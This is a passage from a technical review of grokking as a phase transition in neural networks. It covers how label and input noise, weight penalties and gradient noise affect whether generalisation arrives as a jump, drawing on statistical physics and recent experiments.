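The definition of susceptibility raises another difficulty. It multiplies the variance of *m* across seeds by 50 for every prime, so the peak can grow only if the variance does. As a magnet gets larger, the variance of its magnetisation per atom stays level at a first-order transition and shrinks at a continuous transition or a crossover. Any growth in susceptibility comes from multiplying that variance by the number of atoms. The variance of *m* can grow because *m* has no upper limit, and some of that growth may only mean that networks that generalise reach higher values of *m* when *p* is larger.

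Seeds are also an imperfect substitute for thermal fluctuations. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) found that in a network with 12,000 parameters, tiny rounding differences determined whether the network generalised for about one seed in six, although the overall share of successful seeds barely changed. Averages over 50 seeds should therefore be fairly reliable, but the variance has a sampling error of about 20% even when the values are normally distributed. The choice of training pairs is a source of quenched disorder, but all 50 seeds used the same pairs for each prime and fraction, so the experiment cannot show how far the boundary would move with different pairs.

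Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, varied the training pairs and the starting weights together. They trained a two-layer squaring network with 500 hidden units on clocks of seven sizes *p*, in 350 runs, and recorded when each run first reached 50% test accuracy. The spread of these times, relative to their average, shrank by about 40% each time *p* doubled. The timing of the jump therefore seems to be self-averaging in this network. This jump occurs over training time, so the result does not show that the final state jumps as the amount of data changes.

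### Is it a jump or a kink?

A first-order transition should produce both a deep minimum in the Binder cumulant and two clusters of *m* values. In the first sweep of Bi and colleagues, the minimum extrapolated to 0.00 ± 0.16 for infinitely large *p*, which leans towards a continuous transition. In the second sweep, the minimum was negative for the two largest primes and extrapolated to −0.67 ± 0.11, which points towards a first-order transition. But the individual values of *m* formed a single cluster at every setting near the boundary. Bi and colleagues therefore leave the order of the transition unresolved.

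The two findings are compatible, since a single cluster with a long tail, such as an exponential distribution, can also make *U₄* negative. A few unusual seeds out of 50 could change *U₄* a lot, because its formula contains the fourth power of *m*.

A single cluster does not rule out the first-order account of Rubin and colleagues either. In their mixed phase, every network contains some hidden units that have switched and some that have not, in proportions set by the control parameter. Large networks with different seeds would then have nearly the same mixture and nearly the same *m*. The two clusters would appear among the hidden units of a single network, so a measurement that gives one number per network would miss them.

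## Do wrong labels and noisy inputs blur the jump to generalisation?

Physicists studied how noise affects the jump to generalisation in the 1990s, before anyone had observed grokking, using networks simple enough to solve on paper. In these networks, randomly flipped labels usually mean that the jump requires more data, while noisy inputs can remove some jumps. Later experiments on grokking with wrong labels have mostly measured where the jump happens, not how sharp it is.

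### Why a student with binary weights jumps

Kinzel's student, whose weights are all +1 or −1, learns from a teacher whose answers are all correct. The noise is in the training rule, which sometimes accepts a change that makes the fit worse. To see why the jump survives this noise, consider a student with only a small share *s* of its weights still wrong. Kinzel's formula for the error then reduces to

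error rate ≈ (2/π)√s

A student with 1% of its weights wrong gives wrong answers on about 6% of new inputs, and one with 0.01% wrong still fails on about 0.6%, because the error rate grows as √*s*, where *s* is the fraction of wrong weights. The entropy gained by leaving those weights wrong is only about *s* ln(1/*s*), which is smaller than √*s* when *s* is small enough. The perfect copy is therefore a local minimum of the free energy at any noise level. With few examples, the imperfect student occupies a second minimum, so the change from one to the other is a jump. Kinzel reports that the jump also occurs when the training rule has no noise.

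The jump depends on the weights being binary. A student with continuous weights can approach its teacher gradually, and *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (2020) gives the lowest achievable error as about 0.44/*α* when *α*, the number of examples per weight, is large. The same paper notes that training with weight decay performs about equally well whether the teacher's weights are binary or continuous. Ordinary training would therefore miss the jump even with a binary teacher, because the student has to use the fact that the weights are binary to make the jump.

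Mathematicians have since made the theory of the best possible student rigorous, according to *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* (2022). The paper also finds a first-order jump when there are more than two classes.

### Flipped labels and noisy inputs

Uezu (2001), in *On the conditions for the existence of Perfect Learning and power law*, studied how the binary student behaves when the teacher's answers are unreliable. In one version, the teacher gives the opposite answer with a fixed probability. In another, random noise corrupts the inputs before the teacher answers, so most of the wrong labels lie near the boundary between the two classes. *Unrealizable Learning in Feedforward Neural Networks* interprets input noise as the teacher using some inputs that the student does not receive.

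With a quarter of the labels flipped, the student still jumps to a perfect copy of the teacher, at about *α* = 9.13 examples per weight. Noisy inputs remove the jump, and the error above the unavoidable minimum falls gradually, roughly in proportion to (ln *α*/*α*)².

An argument in the style of Imry and Ma explains why wrong labels and noisy inputs have different effects. A student with *N* weights, a fraction *s* of them wrong, disagrees with a perfect copy of the teacher on about *αN*√*s* of the *αN* training examples, all of them close to the decision boundary. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, the perfect copy still matches three quarters of the labels on these examples, so its lead over the student, counted in labels matched, is proportional to √*s*. If the inputs are noisy instead, the perfect copy matches only slightly more than half of these labels. The excess over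 half is itself proportional to √*s*, so the lead is proportional to *s*.

However, an imperfect student may fit the noisy labels better by luck. There are about exp(*Ns* ln(1/*s*)) students with a share *s* of wrong weights, and the luckiest of them gains an amount proportional to *s*^(3/4). Leaving out constants and logarithms, the comparison is:

| Share of wrong weights | Lead of the perfect copy, flipped labels | Luck of the best imperfect student | Lead of the perfect copy, noisy inputs |
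|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.00003 | 0.000001 |

With flipped labels, the perfect copy's lead in fitting the data is larger than what a wrong student can gain by chance, and the margin grows as *s* shrinks. The perfect copy therefore remains a separate state that the student can jump to. With noisy inputs, the chance gain is larger than the lead whenever *s* is below about 1/*α*². Some slightly wrong student then always fits the data better than the perfect copy, and more data only brings the best student gradually closer to it.

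Uezu's own calculation is more precise but relies on an unproved assumption about how the good students cluster. To check it, Uezu enumerated every possible student with up to 20 weights. With flipped labels, only one best student remained once there were more than about 25 examples per weight for students with 10 weights, and more than about 22 for those with 15. This threshold fell toward the predicted 9.13 as the number of weights increased, but was still far above it. With noisy inputs, the apparent threshold rose with the number of weights, as one would expect if no true jump exists.

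### Networks that guess before they generalise

Some networks with continuous weights also jump to generalisation. Schottky and Krey (1997), in *Phase transitions in the generalization behaviour of multilayer perceptrons*, studied two-layer networks in which each hidden unit receives a separate group of inputs and outputs +1 or −1. A fixed rule combines the hidden outputs into a final answer. If the rule is a majority vote, the network generalises from the first examples, because each hidden unit is correlated with the answer. If the rule multiplies three hidden outputs together, one or two of them alone give no information about the answer, so the network guesses until it has enough data, then suddenly starts to generalise.

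Let *q* be the overlap between student and teacher, and let *n* be the smallest number of hidden units whose joint output carries information about the answer. For small *q*, the free energy per weight contains two terms:

cost of leaving the guessing state ≈ q²/4

gain from fitting the examples ≈ αcqⁿ

where *c* depends on the rule and the noise. When *n* is 3 or more, the gain is smaller than the cost near *q* = 0, however much data there is. The guessing state therefore stays metastable and the student can leave it only by jumping. Noise reduces *c* but does not change *n*, so it delays the jump without making it gradual. When *n* is 2, both terms grow as *q*², and the transition can be either continuous or first-order.

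Noise can delay the jump considerably. If the two answers are equally common and a share *φ* of the labels is flipped, the effective number of examples is multiplied by (1 − 2*φ*)². The student then needs about 1.6 times as much data with 10% of the labels flipped, 4 times as much with 25%, and 25 times as much with 40%. Input noise as strong as the signal multiplies the data requirement by 2ⁿ, or 8 for the three-unit product. These factors are only estimates for first-order jumps, because they come from the behaviour near *q* = 0.

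Schottky and Krey found one jump that survived output noise but disappeared with input noise. Their network has four hidden units and gives a positive answer when exactly one or all four of them are positive. It generalises partially from the start and later jumps to a better state. This intermediate jump does not start from the guessing state, so the argument about *q*ⁿ does not apply to it. They did not check whether other intermediate jumps behave the same way.

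Input noise also slows learning after a jump. The error falls as 1/√*α* instead of 1/*α*, so four times as much data only halves the error.

These results assume that the student knows how noisy the labels are and does not try to fit them all. Schottky and Krey found that when a single-layer student fitted every label, including the flipped ones, its overlap with the teacher began to fall as the number of examples approached the maximum the student could fit. Networks that grok usually fit every training label before they generalise, so the theory may be too optimistic for them.

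### When one item decides the label

*Phase Transitions in Learning Driven by Extremal Data* (Levien and GrandPre, October 2026) analyzes noise in a task where each example is a large set of items and the label is the highest score in the set. For example, the items could be antibody sequences and the label could be how strongly the best one binds. Some sets contain a planted item that points in the direction the network has to learn. The network averages its own scores for the items, giving more weight to higher ones.

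For very large sets, the weight on the planted item jumps from 0 to 1 when the network's alignment with the true direction passes a threshold. Below the threshold, the training signal for the alignment is zero, so a network that starts there gets stuck.

Noise added to the label after the highest score has been chosen raises the average loss by a constant and leaves the gradient unchanged. Noise added to each item's score before the choice increases the labels of sets without a planted item by a factor of √(*ρ*² + *σ*²)/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the spread of ordinary items' scores and *σ* is the spread of the noise. Neither kind of noise moves the threshold, which depends only on the network's own scores. But if the noise added before the choice is too strong, an ordinary item often outscores the planted one by chance, and the labels no longer identify the planted item. For the settings in Levien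 and GrandPre's simulations, this happens when the noise is about 3.7 times the spread of the ordinary scores.

This calculation averages over unlimited data, so the network cannot memorise particular wrong labels. Memorisation is the main complication in grokking experiments.

### Grokking with wrong labels

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) ran the main experiment on wrong labels in *To Grok or Not to Grok*. They trained a two-layer network with 500 squaring units to add numbers modulo 97, and replaced some of the training labels with random numbers. In their standard example, the network trained on half of all pairs with 35% of the labels replaced, so it saw about 3,060 correct labels and 1,650 random ones. Even without weight decay or dropout, the network memorised almost all the wrong labels and still answered almost all the test pairs correctly.

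They repeated the experiment for 17 amounts of data and 19 shares of wrong labels, at several strengths of weight decay and dropout, and sorted the trained networks into six phases:

| Phase | Test accuracy | Wrong training labels | Typical conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | at least 90% | memorised | no regularization |
| Partial inversion | at least 90% | partly memorised | moderate regularization, or plenty of data |
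| Full inversion | at least 90% | ignored | stronger regularization |
| Memorization | below 90% | memorised | little data or many wrong labels |
| Forgetting | below 90% | not retained | very strong weight decay |
| Confusion | below 90% | not fully memorised | very strong dropout |

"Inversion" means test accuracy is higher than training accuracy. In full inversion, the network gives the true sum even for pairs whose training label is wrong, so with 35% of the labels replaced it scores only about 65% on the training set. In the standard example, a weight decay of 0 led to coexistence, 5 to partial inversion, 15 to full inversion and 20 to forgetting. A network in the forgetting phase generalises at first, but its weights then shrink until it answers at random.

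Weight decay also moved the boundary between memorization and coexistence to smaller amounts of data, so it can compensate for some of the noise.

The phases depend on the loss, the type of regularization and the activation function. When Doshi and colleagues replaced the squared error with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the network needed much more regularization to withstand wrong labels. In small transformers, dropout mostly enlarged the confusion phase, and full inversion required weight decay. The forgetting phase disappeared when they replaced the squaring units with ordinary ReLU units.

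### Two kinds of hidden unit

A network that generalises and memorises at once could do both with the same hidden units or with different ones. To find out, Doshi and colleagues split each unit's weights into waves of different frequencies and calculated the inverse participation ratio

IPR = Σ aₖ² / (Σ aₖ)²

where *aₖ* is the squared strength of wave *k*. The ratio is 1 if a single wave holds all the strength, and 1/97 if 97 waves share it equally. It is the reciprocal of the kind of participation ratio that Guo and colleagues used to count features.

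In the coexistence phase, the units of a single network formed two clusters, one with high ratios and one with low. Doshi and colleagues removed units one at a time. Removing the units with the lowest ratios first lowered accuracy on the wrong labels, but accuracy on the test pairs and the correctly labelled training pairs stayed high. Removing the units with the highest ratios first lowered test accuracy, but the network still reproduced the wrong labels. The periodic units, which have high ratios, therefore compute the general rule, while the low-ratio units memorise the wrong labels.

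The first-order account of Rubin and colleagues also predicts two clusters among the hidden units. But in their mixed phase the low cluster consists of units that have not yet switched to a wave, whereas here it serves a separate function, so these clusters are not direct evidence for that account. They do suggest one way a jump could survive wrong labels. An impurity in a magnet affects the atoms around it, but a network with spare units can store its wrong labels in some units and keep the periodic structure largely intact in the others.

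Weight decay and dropout moved units from the low cluster to the high one. Doshi and colleagues suggest that dropout favours the rule because a wide network has several units for each frequency and can still apply the rule after losing one, whereas a memorised exception has no spare units. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activity, left both clusters in place but reduced the output of the memorising units.

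### The sudden loss of wrong labels

With enough regularization, training passes through two sudden changes. The network first groks, reaching high accuracy on both the training and test pairs. Later its training accuracy drops abruptly, from 100% to about 65% in the standard example, as it unlearns the wrong labels.

This drop may look sharper than the change inside the network. For a pair with a wrong label, the network's outputs have two peaks, one at the wrong label and one at the true sum, and accuracy depends only on which is higher. If weight decay lowers all the wrong peaks gradually and at a similar rate, many will fall below the true ones at about the same time. Doshi and colleagues show the peaks only for fully trained networks. In these, the wrong peak is higher in coexistence, about level with the true one in partial inversion, and strongly suppressed in full inversion.

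As weight decay increases, the final state changes less abruptly. Partial inversion, in which a network keeps some wrong labels and drops others, is an intermediate state between memorising them all and ignoring them. This resembles smearing, with individual labels switching separately. It could also reflect unfinished training, since these runs lasted only 2,000 steps.

### A rule that test accuracy misses

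Liu and Lu (May 2026) found in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* that a network can contain the correct rule even when wrong training labels make its answers inaccurate. They trained two-layer ReLU networks of many widths on arithmetic modulo 113 for 200,000 passes through the data. After training, they kept only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit's output weights and the matching frequency in its input weights. The filtered networks reached nearly perfect test accuracy even when 80% of the training labels were wrong.

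The filter uses the knowledge that the solution is periodic, but this alone does not supply the rule for addition. A unit adds correctly only if the starting points of its two input waves also add up to that of its output wave. The filter does not impose this relation, yet the trained units approximately satisfied it. Their deviation generally grew with the share of wrong labels, so the internal solution became less accurate as noise increased.

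Some of these networks would count as failures to generalise if judged by test accuracy alone. A researcher who uses test accuracy as the order parameter could therefore conclude that noise had destroyed the transition when it had only hidden the result.

Liu and Lu also found a less clear separation than Doshi and colleagues did between units that hold the rule and units that hold memorised labels. Removing the less periodic units improved test accuracy, especially with few wrong labels, but helped much less than filtering every unit. They conclude that the rule is spread across the network and mixed with memorised labels inside individual units. The two studies used different units and losses, which may explain the difference. In a transformer, a similar filter raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8% and cut accuracy on the wrong labels from 100% to 36.8%.

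They also find that networks memorise wrong labels slightly earlier than correct ones. Their evidence from images of handwritten digits is weak. After one pass, the network matched 2.9% of the correct labels and 10.9% of the wrong ones. But a network that gets 2.9% of the digits right and has learned nothing about the wrong labels would match about 10.8% of those labels by chance, because each wrong label is one of the nine other digits.

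### Has anyone measured the width of the jump?

No study seems to have measured how the width of the grokking transition changes as the share of wrong labels rises. Doshi and colleagues drew their phase boundaries where accuracy crosses fixed cut-offs such as 90%, which gives an equally clean boundary whether accuracy rises gradually or jumps. Neighbouring settings on their grid also differ by five percentage points, so a narrower transition would fall between them. Liu and Lu report that networks grok earlier when fewer labels are wrong, and that weak weight decay can make grokking both late and slow, but they did not measure the transition's width.

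Other work gives only hints. *From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure* (2026) describes a "phase transition" in a network for graph data when about half of the labels are noisy. But the error rose only from 4.69 to 5.23 between 40% and 60% noise, with an uncertainty of more than 1 on each value, which looks like a gradual decline in performance. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) calls the transition less sharp when label noise drives it, but that noise is redrawn at every step, so it is not quenched disorder.

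A proper test would have to separate the effect of disorder from the effect of losing useful data. In the standard example of Doshi and colleagues, only 32.5% of all pairs have a correct label, so a shift in the boundary could come largely from having fewer correct examples. Researchers could avoid this by adding wrong labels while keeping the number of correct ones constant. They would also need to test several clock sizes and closely spaced amounts of data, and choose new wrong labels for each run. The second sweep of Bi and colleagues used only correct labels and took 3,300 runs, so a similar sweep at five noise levels would take about 16,500.

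## What do weight penalties and gradient noise do to a jump?

Even when every label is correct, most networks train with a weight penalty and on small random batches, which add noise to the gradient. The penalty can create a jump where learning would otherwise be gradual. Gradient noise mainly affects when the jump happens, and thermal physics describes that effect only partly.

### How a penalty creates a jump

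In *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Ziyin and Ueda (2022) studied linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. They proved that the effect of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, depends on depth. As the penalty grows, the best network changes smoothly if it has no hidden layers. With one hidden layer, it goes through a continuous transition to a network that has learned nothing. With two or more, that transition is first-order, meaning that the best network jumps to the one that has learned nothing.

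A network with one weight per layer shows why. Suppose that the right answer is always *η* times the input, and that each of *k* layers multiplies its input by the same weight *s*. The whole network then multiplies by *λ* = *s^k*, and training minimises

½(s^k − η)² + (kβ/2)s²

where *β* is the strength of the penalty. The signal has to pass through every layer, so a small *s* lowers the error term by only about *ηs^k*, while the penalty rises as *s*².

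| Layers of weights | Hidden layers | Best value of *λ* as *β* increases | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | η/(1 + β), never zero | none |
| 2 | 1 | η − β, then zero once *β* reaches *η* | continuous |
| 3 | 2 | falls to η/2, then jumps to zero | first-order |

With two layers, the gain and the penalty both grow as *s*², so the network learns something whenever *η* is larger than *β*. With three layers, the gain grows as *s*³, which is smaller than the *s*² penalty when *s* is near zero. A network with tiny weights therefore always does better in the short run by shrinking them further, however weak the penalty. Schottky and Krey's networks that multiply three hidden outputs get stuck at chance-level performance for much the same reason.

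Ziyin and Ueda saw the same pattern in trained networks. The network with one hidden layer had a kink at a penalty of about 0.45, and the one with two hidden layers had a jump at about 0.15. They also suggest removing the trap by penalising a higher power of the weights. With two hidden layers, a fourth-power penalty is weaker than the cubic gain near zero, so the network no longer has a stable state in which it learns nothing.

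### The thresholds in a three-layer network

For three layers, we can write the energy in terms of *λ*, the strength with which the network has learned the feature:

E(λ) = ½(λ − η)² + (3β/2)λ^(2/3)

Away from zero, the slope of this curve vanishes when

β = λ^(1/3)(η − λ)

The right-hand side is largest at *λ* = *η*/4. Non-zero solutions therefore exist only up to

β = 3(η/4)^(4/3)

To compare energies, we can put the condition for *β* back into *E*. Any non-zero solution turns out to lie *λ*(*η*/2 − *λ*) above the zero solution. The two are equal when *λ* = *η*/2, which happens at

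β = (η/2)^(4/3)

Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, derived both thresholds for linear networks of any depth and with any number of features. For a feature of strength 0.8 in a three-layer network, the energies are equal at a penalty of 0.295 and the non-zero solution disappears at 0.351:

| Penalty *β* | Learned strength *λ* | Energy relative to the zero state | Barrier out of the zero state | Barrier out of the learned state |
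|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | −0.197 | 0.0008 | 0.198 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | −0.087 | 0.006 | 0.094 |
| 0.295 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 0.32 | 0.34 | +0.020 | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| 0.351 | 0.20 | +0.040 | 0.040 | 0 |

The learned state is metastable at penalties between 0.295 and 0.351. If we slowly raise the penalty on a trained network without noise, the network keeps the feature until 0.351, where *λ* drops from 0.2 to zero. If we then lower the penalty, the network doesn't recover the feature at 0.351 or at 0.295, because the zero state remains a well at every positive penalty. But the barrier around that well shrinks roughly as *β*³/(2*η*²) as the penalty falls, so halving a weak penalty cuts it to about an eighth.

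Experiments agree fairly well with the upper threshold. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner trained a three-layer linear network on two features with strengths 0.9 and 0.8. The error changed abruptly at penalties of 0.42 and 0.36. According to the formula, the learned states disappear at 0.411 and 0.351.

This kind of jump does not require a large system, unlike the transition of a magnet at non-zero temperature. Ladewig and colleagues point out that a network without noise sits in one state, so the lowest-energy state can switch abruptly even in a network with three weights.

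Limited training data blurs the transition only when results are averaged across training sets. Ladewig and colleagues averaged the learned strengths over 1,000 to 100,000 random training sets, mainly in networks with one hidden layer, and found a gradual onset of learning. Each set has slightly different correlations and therefore its own threshold. In the three-layer formula, for example, a 3% difference in *η* moves both thresholds by about 4%.

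Linear networks are much simpler than those used in practice, but some of this carries over to nonlinear networks. Ladewig and colleagues found similar jumps in 20 runs of a network with tanh units, although its data were Gaussian and a linear network would have fitted them equally well. Recognising handwritten digits is a more demanding task, and a network that learned it used sigmoid units, which also have an S-shaped response. As the penalty weakened, the effective number of directions used by each layer rose in distinct steps. Below a penalty of about 0.02, however, the strengths of these directions no longer showed sudden onsets, and the linear description failed.

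### Gradient noise as an effective temperature

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains on random batches. Its effective temperature *T* is proportional to the learning rate *ε* divided by the batch size *B*. This is because the random part of each step has a variance proportional to *ε*²/*B*, and moving a given distance downhill takes a number of steps proportional to 1/*ε*. The total variance over that distance is therefore proportional to *ε*/*B*.

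In physics, the average time that heat takes to carry a system over a barrier of height *ΔE* is approximately

τ ≈ τ₀ exp(ΔE/T)

where *τ₀* is a basic time that depends on the shape of the well. This is the Arrhenius law. If the barrier is five times *T*, the wait is about 150 times *τ₀*. Doubling the batch size then lengthens the wait to about 22,000 times *τ₀*.

Suppose for now that gradient noise acts exactly like heat, and that training can last about 22,000 times *τ₀*. The network can then cross barriers up to about ten times *T*. For the feature of strength 0.8, this changes where we would see the jumps:

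| Effective temperature *T* | Penalty at which a falling penalty restores the feature | Penalty at which a rising penalty removes it |
|---|---|---|
| no noise | never | 0.351 |
| 0.001 | about 0.23 | about 0.317 |
| 0.002 | about 0.288 | about 0.298 |

More noise brings both jumps closer to 0.295, where the best state changes. In this picture, moderate gradient noise narrows the hysteresis and shifts the observed jump without making it gradual. If training lasted long enough for many crossings in both directions, the share of time spent in each state would change smoothly with the penalty, over a range proportional to *T*. If *T* were much larger than the barriers, the network would move freely between the two states and there would be no separate jumps.

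### A random moment, but a full step

Ersoy and Wiesner measured how long networks stay trapped. They first trained the two-feature network at a penalty just strong enough to remove the weaker feature, then lowered the penalty and continued training. These networks trained for about 5,500 more epochs, or passes through the data, before they suddenly learned the weaker feature. Networks with random starting weights learned both features in about 10 epochs. Networks that had lost both features relearned them one at a time, taking more than 10,000 epochs in total.

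To compare the waits with the Arrhenius law, they used five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005, with 50 seeds for each. The logarithm of the average waiting time was close to a linear function of *B/ε*, with an *R*² of 0.991. (An *R*² of 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a straight line.)

That is weaker support than it may seem. If there were no barrier and the network just moved more slowly at lower learning rates, the waiting time would be proportional to 1/*ε*, and the same five learning rates would still give an *R*² of about 0.91. The batch size was also 64 throughout, so the experiment varied only one term of the ratio.

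The slope of the line implies a barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05, but Ersoy and Wiesner calculate a barrier of only 0.003 along the easiest path. They attribute the difference to the network's many other directions. In the standard formula, however, those directions change *τ₀*, which moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

If a trapped network has the same small chance of escaping at every step, the share of runs that have escaped by time *t* is

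1 − exp(−t/τ)

With an average wait of 5,500 epochs, about 17% of runs would have escaped after 1,000 epochs, 63% after 5,500 and 86% after 11,000. The learning curve averaged over runs would take about 12,000 epochs to rise from 10% to 90% of its final height, although each run would make the whole change in a single step at a random time. In the three-layer example at a penalty of 0.2, every escaping run goes from *λ* = 0 to about 0.56, because weak noise hardly moves the bottoms of the wells.

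This also makes waiting times hard to measure. If the chance of escape is constant, the standard deviation of the waiting time equals its average. A single run therefore gives a very rough estimate of *τ*, and even an average over 50 seeds has an error of about 14%.

### Where the comparison with heat fails

The strength of gradient noise depends on the network's weights, unlike the temperature of a solid, which is the same everywhere. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021) showed in *Power-law escape rate of SGD* that, for squared error, the variance of the noise near a minimum is approximately proportional to the loss. When a network fits its examples well, their individual gradients are small, so the choice of examples in a batch makes little difference. In image classifiers trained on photographs of clothing and everyday objects, the noise was roughly proportional to the loss late in training.

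The escape rate then depends on the ratio between the loss at the top of the barrier, *L_s*, and the loss at the bottom of the well, *L₀*. The waiting time becomes a power of this ratio:

τ ∝ (L_s/L₀)^(B/(εh) + 1 − n/2)

where *h* measures the curvature of the well in the direction of escape, and *n* is the number of directions in which the well is steep. Compare a barrier that raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.02 with one that raises it from 1.00 to 1.01. Both have a height of 0.01, so the Arrhenius law gives them the same exponential factor. In the power law, the logarithm of the loss ratio is about 70 times larger for the first, so escaping from the low-loss well can take vastly longer.

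The measurements of Ersoy and Wiesner cannot distinguish the two laws. The power law has *B/ε* in its exponent, so the logarithm of the waiting time is again linear in *B/ε*. Distinguishing the laws would require measuring wells with the same barrier height but different losses.

Mori and colleagues tested their formula on linear regression and on a network with ten hidden units that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. They measured how long the loss took to reach a given threshold, averaged over 100 runs, and the times followed a power law. They did not test escape directly, because they did not identify an actual barrier, and they chose *n* = 9 to fit the network's results. Still, they seem right that if a network fits every example perfectly, the noise from the choice of batch disappears and cannot move the network's weights.

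A weight penalty prevents this by keeping the network from fitting the data perfectly, but gradient noise still differs from heat in a second way. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in $L_2$-regularized linear DNNs*, proved that some escapes can happen in only one direction. They studied linear networks that have at least two hidden layers and fill in the missing entries of a table. A network's rank is the number of independent features it uses. With a small enough penalty and learning rate, SGD always has some chance of moving to a lower rank, but no chance of returning to a higher one.

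The three-layer example suggests why. When a feature's weights have a small size *s*, the data's push on each weight and the random part of that push are both proportional to *s*², while the penalty's pull toward zero is proportional to *s*. Close enough to zero, the penalty is stronger whichever examples are in the batch. Gradient noise fades as the weights shrink, unlike heat, which would keep shaking them even at zero.

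Wang and Jacot trained a three-layer network to fill in the missing entry of a two-by-two table whose other entries were 1, 1 and 0.25. A single feature can explain the table only if the missing entry is 4, but ordinary gradient descent almost always finds a solution with two features and a small value there. They trained the network with a large weight penalty and learning rate. At several points they copied it and trained the copy further with small values of both, to see which solution the network was near. Only copies made after about step 2,000 filled in the missing entry correctly, and the ratio between the two features' strengths dropped at the same point.

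Here too, noise causes a sudden gain in generalisation, but the gain happens because the network loses a feature. When the known entry was 0.1 instead of 0.25, which makes the task harder, none of the five three-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but all five four-layer networks did, each at a different time.

Wang and Jacot conclude that temperature is the wrong model for SGD. A thermal system visits its wells according to their energy and can always return to one it has left. In SGD, rank determines where the network settles, and in the long run it keeps at most one feature, even if the data contain more. They acknowledge that the average wait for such a jump can be extremely long, so training may never reach this state in practice. Tuning the learning rate does not always help either, since *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) describes landscapes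 in which escape is arbitrarily slow at any learning rate.

The proof is hard to reconcile with the trapped networks of Ersoy and Wiesner, which gained a feature. The penalty and learning rate in that experiment may have been too large for the theorem to apply. The paper gives the penalty as 0.32 in the text and 0.03 in the caption of the graph, so its actual strength is unclear. At 0.32, the state with both features has the higher energy in the worked example, so the noise would have moved the network to a worse state. At 0.03, the barrier is only about 0.00002, so something other than a barrier may have delayed the networks.

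The experiment is also limited as an explanation of grokking, because Ersoy and Wiesner started the trapped networks in the trap, and networks with random starting weights showed no delay. In a separate run, the curve looked more like grokking: test error stayed well above training error for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply. This network also started in the trap. It had only 25 training examples and a stated batch size of 64, so unless the batches repeated examples, every batch contained the whole training set and there was no gradient noise.

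### Long delays without gradient noise

A network can wait a long time and then change suddenly without crossing a barrier. In the three-layer example with no penalty, the zero state is a flat region instead of a well. While the weights are small, each grows at a rate of *ηs*², so a weight that starts at *s₀* reaches a substantial size after a time of about

t ≈ 1/(ηs₀)

The weight takes 90% of that time to grow tenfold. If it starts at 0.001, the network's output at that point is still only a millionth of its input, and nearly all the visible learning happens in the last tenth of the time. Halving the initial weights doubles the delay.

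*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* describes a different delay, which begins with large weights and requires a weight penalty. Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer network to add numbers modulo 97 on 40% of the pairs, using all of these training pairs at every step so that there was no gradient noise. The network fitted the training pairs within a million steps, with its test accuracy still close to chance. Test accuracy jumped to 100% after roughly ten times as many steps. Larger starting weights or weaker weight decay delayed the jump further.

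Their explanation is that training favours different solutions early and late. If the starting weights are large, tiny changes in them are enough to fit the training data. The network then works with the more or less random features it started with, and typically generalises poorly. Meanwhile, weight decay shrinks the weights. If they start at *α* times a standard size, their scale after a time *t* is about

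αe^(−βt)

Once the scale has fallen to about 1, small changes are no longer enough, and the network has to learn new features. It then moves towards the solution that fits the data with the smallest weights. This happens at about

t ≈ ln(α)/β

Halving the penalty doubles the delay, and so does squaring *α*. For classification, Lyu and colleagues proved that this change is sharp when *α* is very large. Just before the predicted time, say at 99% of it, the network still behaves as if its features were fixed, but just after the predicted time it no longer does.

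The change is sharp only in the limit of large *α*, and only in the sense that it is short compared with the delay. At 90% of the predicted time, the weights are still *α*^0.1 times the standard size, which is only 1.6 times for *α* = 100. A factor of 10 would require an *α* of ten billion. The theorem therefore gives a reason for the sharpness but does not determine how sharp the change is in an ordinary network.

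In this account, weight decay sets when the jump happens, and every run with the same starting weights and training data would jump at the same moment. Without weight decay, the modular-addition network still generalised perfectly in the end, but its test accuracy no longer rose sharply. Lyu and colleagues also built a task where the early solution generalises and the late one does not. The network reached perfect test accuracy and then suddenly lost much of it, which they call "misgrokking".

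The modular-addition result shows that grokking does not require gradient noise. Manir and Rupa's runs, which also used all the training pairs at every step, support this. Noise may still shorten or lengthen the delay in other networks. It could also help with the slow relaxation described in the glass account, which involves no barrier.

### When noise itself drives feature learning

Noise can also replace weight decay. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, studied training in which the labels receive new random errors at every step. Because these errors keep changing, the network cannot memorise them as it can the fixed wrong labels in the phases of Doshi and colleagues. The noise persists even after the network has found the right answer.

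Their network begins in the same kind of state as that of Lyu and colleagues, with features that hardly change. Each hidden unit has a list of input weights *w* and a single output weight *a*, and *a* is much smaller than *w*. Let *g* be the error on the current example *x*, including the label noise. After one step with learning rate *ε*, the difference between the squared sizes of the two sets of weights changes by exactly

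Δ(|w|² − a²) = −ε²g²[(w·x)² − a²|x|²]

The first term in the brackets is usually larger because *a* is small, so the difference shrinks. The sign of the error does not matter because *g* is squared. Positive and negative label errors make the output weight swing, and each swing slightly reduces the input weights. If the labels were noise-free and perfectly fitted, *g* would be zero and the shrinking would stop.

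Once the input weights have shrunk enough, the hidden units turn towards the direction of the true solution and the network learns features. The time needed to leave the initial regime is proportional to 1/(*σ*²*ε*²), where *σ* is the size of the label noise, so doubling the noise cuts this time to a quarter. For the later phase, when the hidden units align, the proof assumes ordinary gradient descent without label noise.

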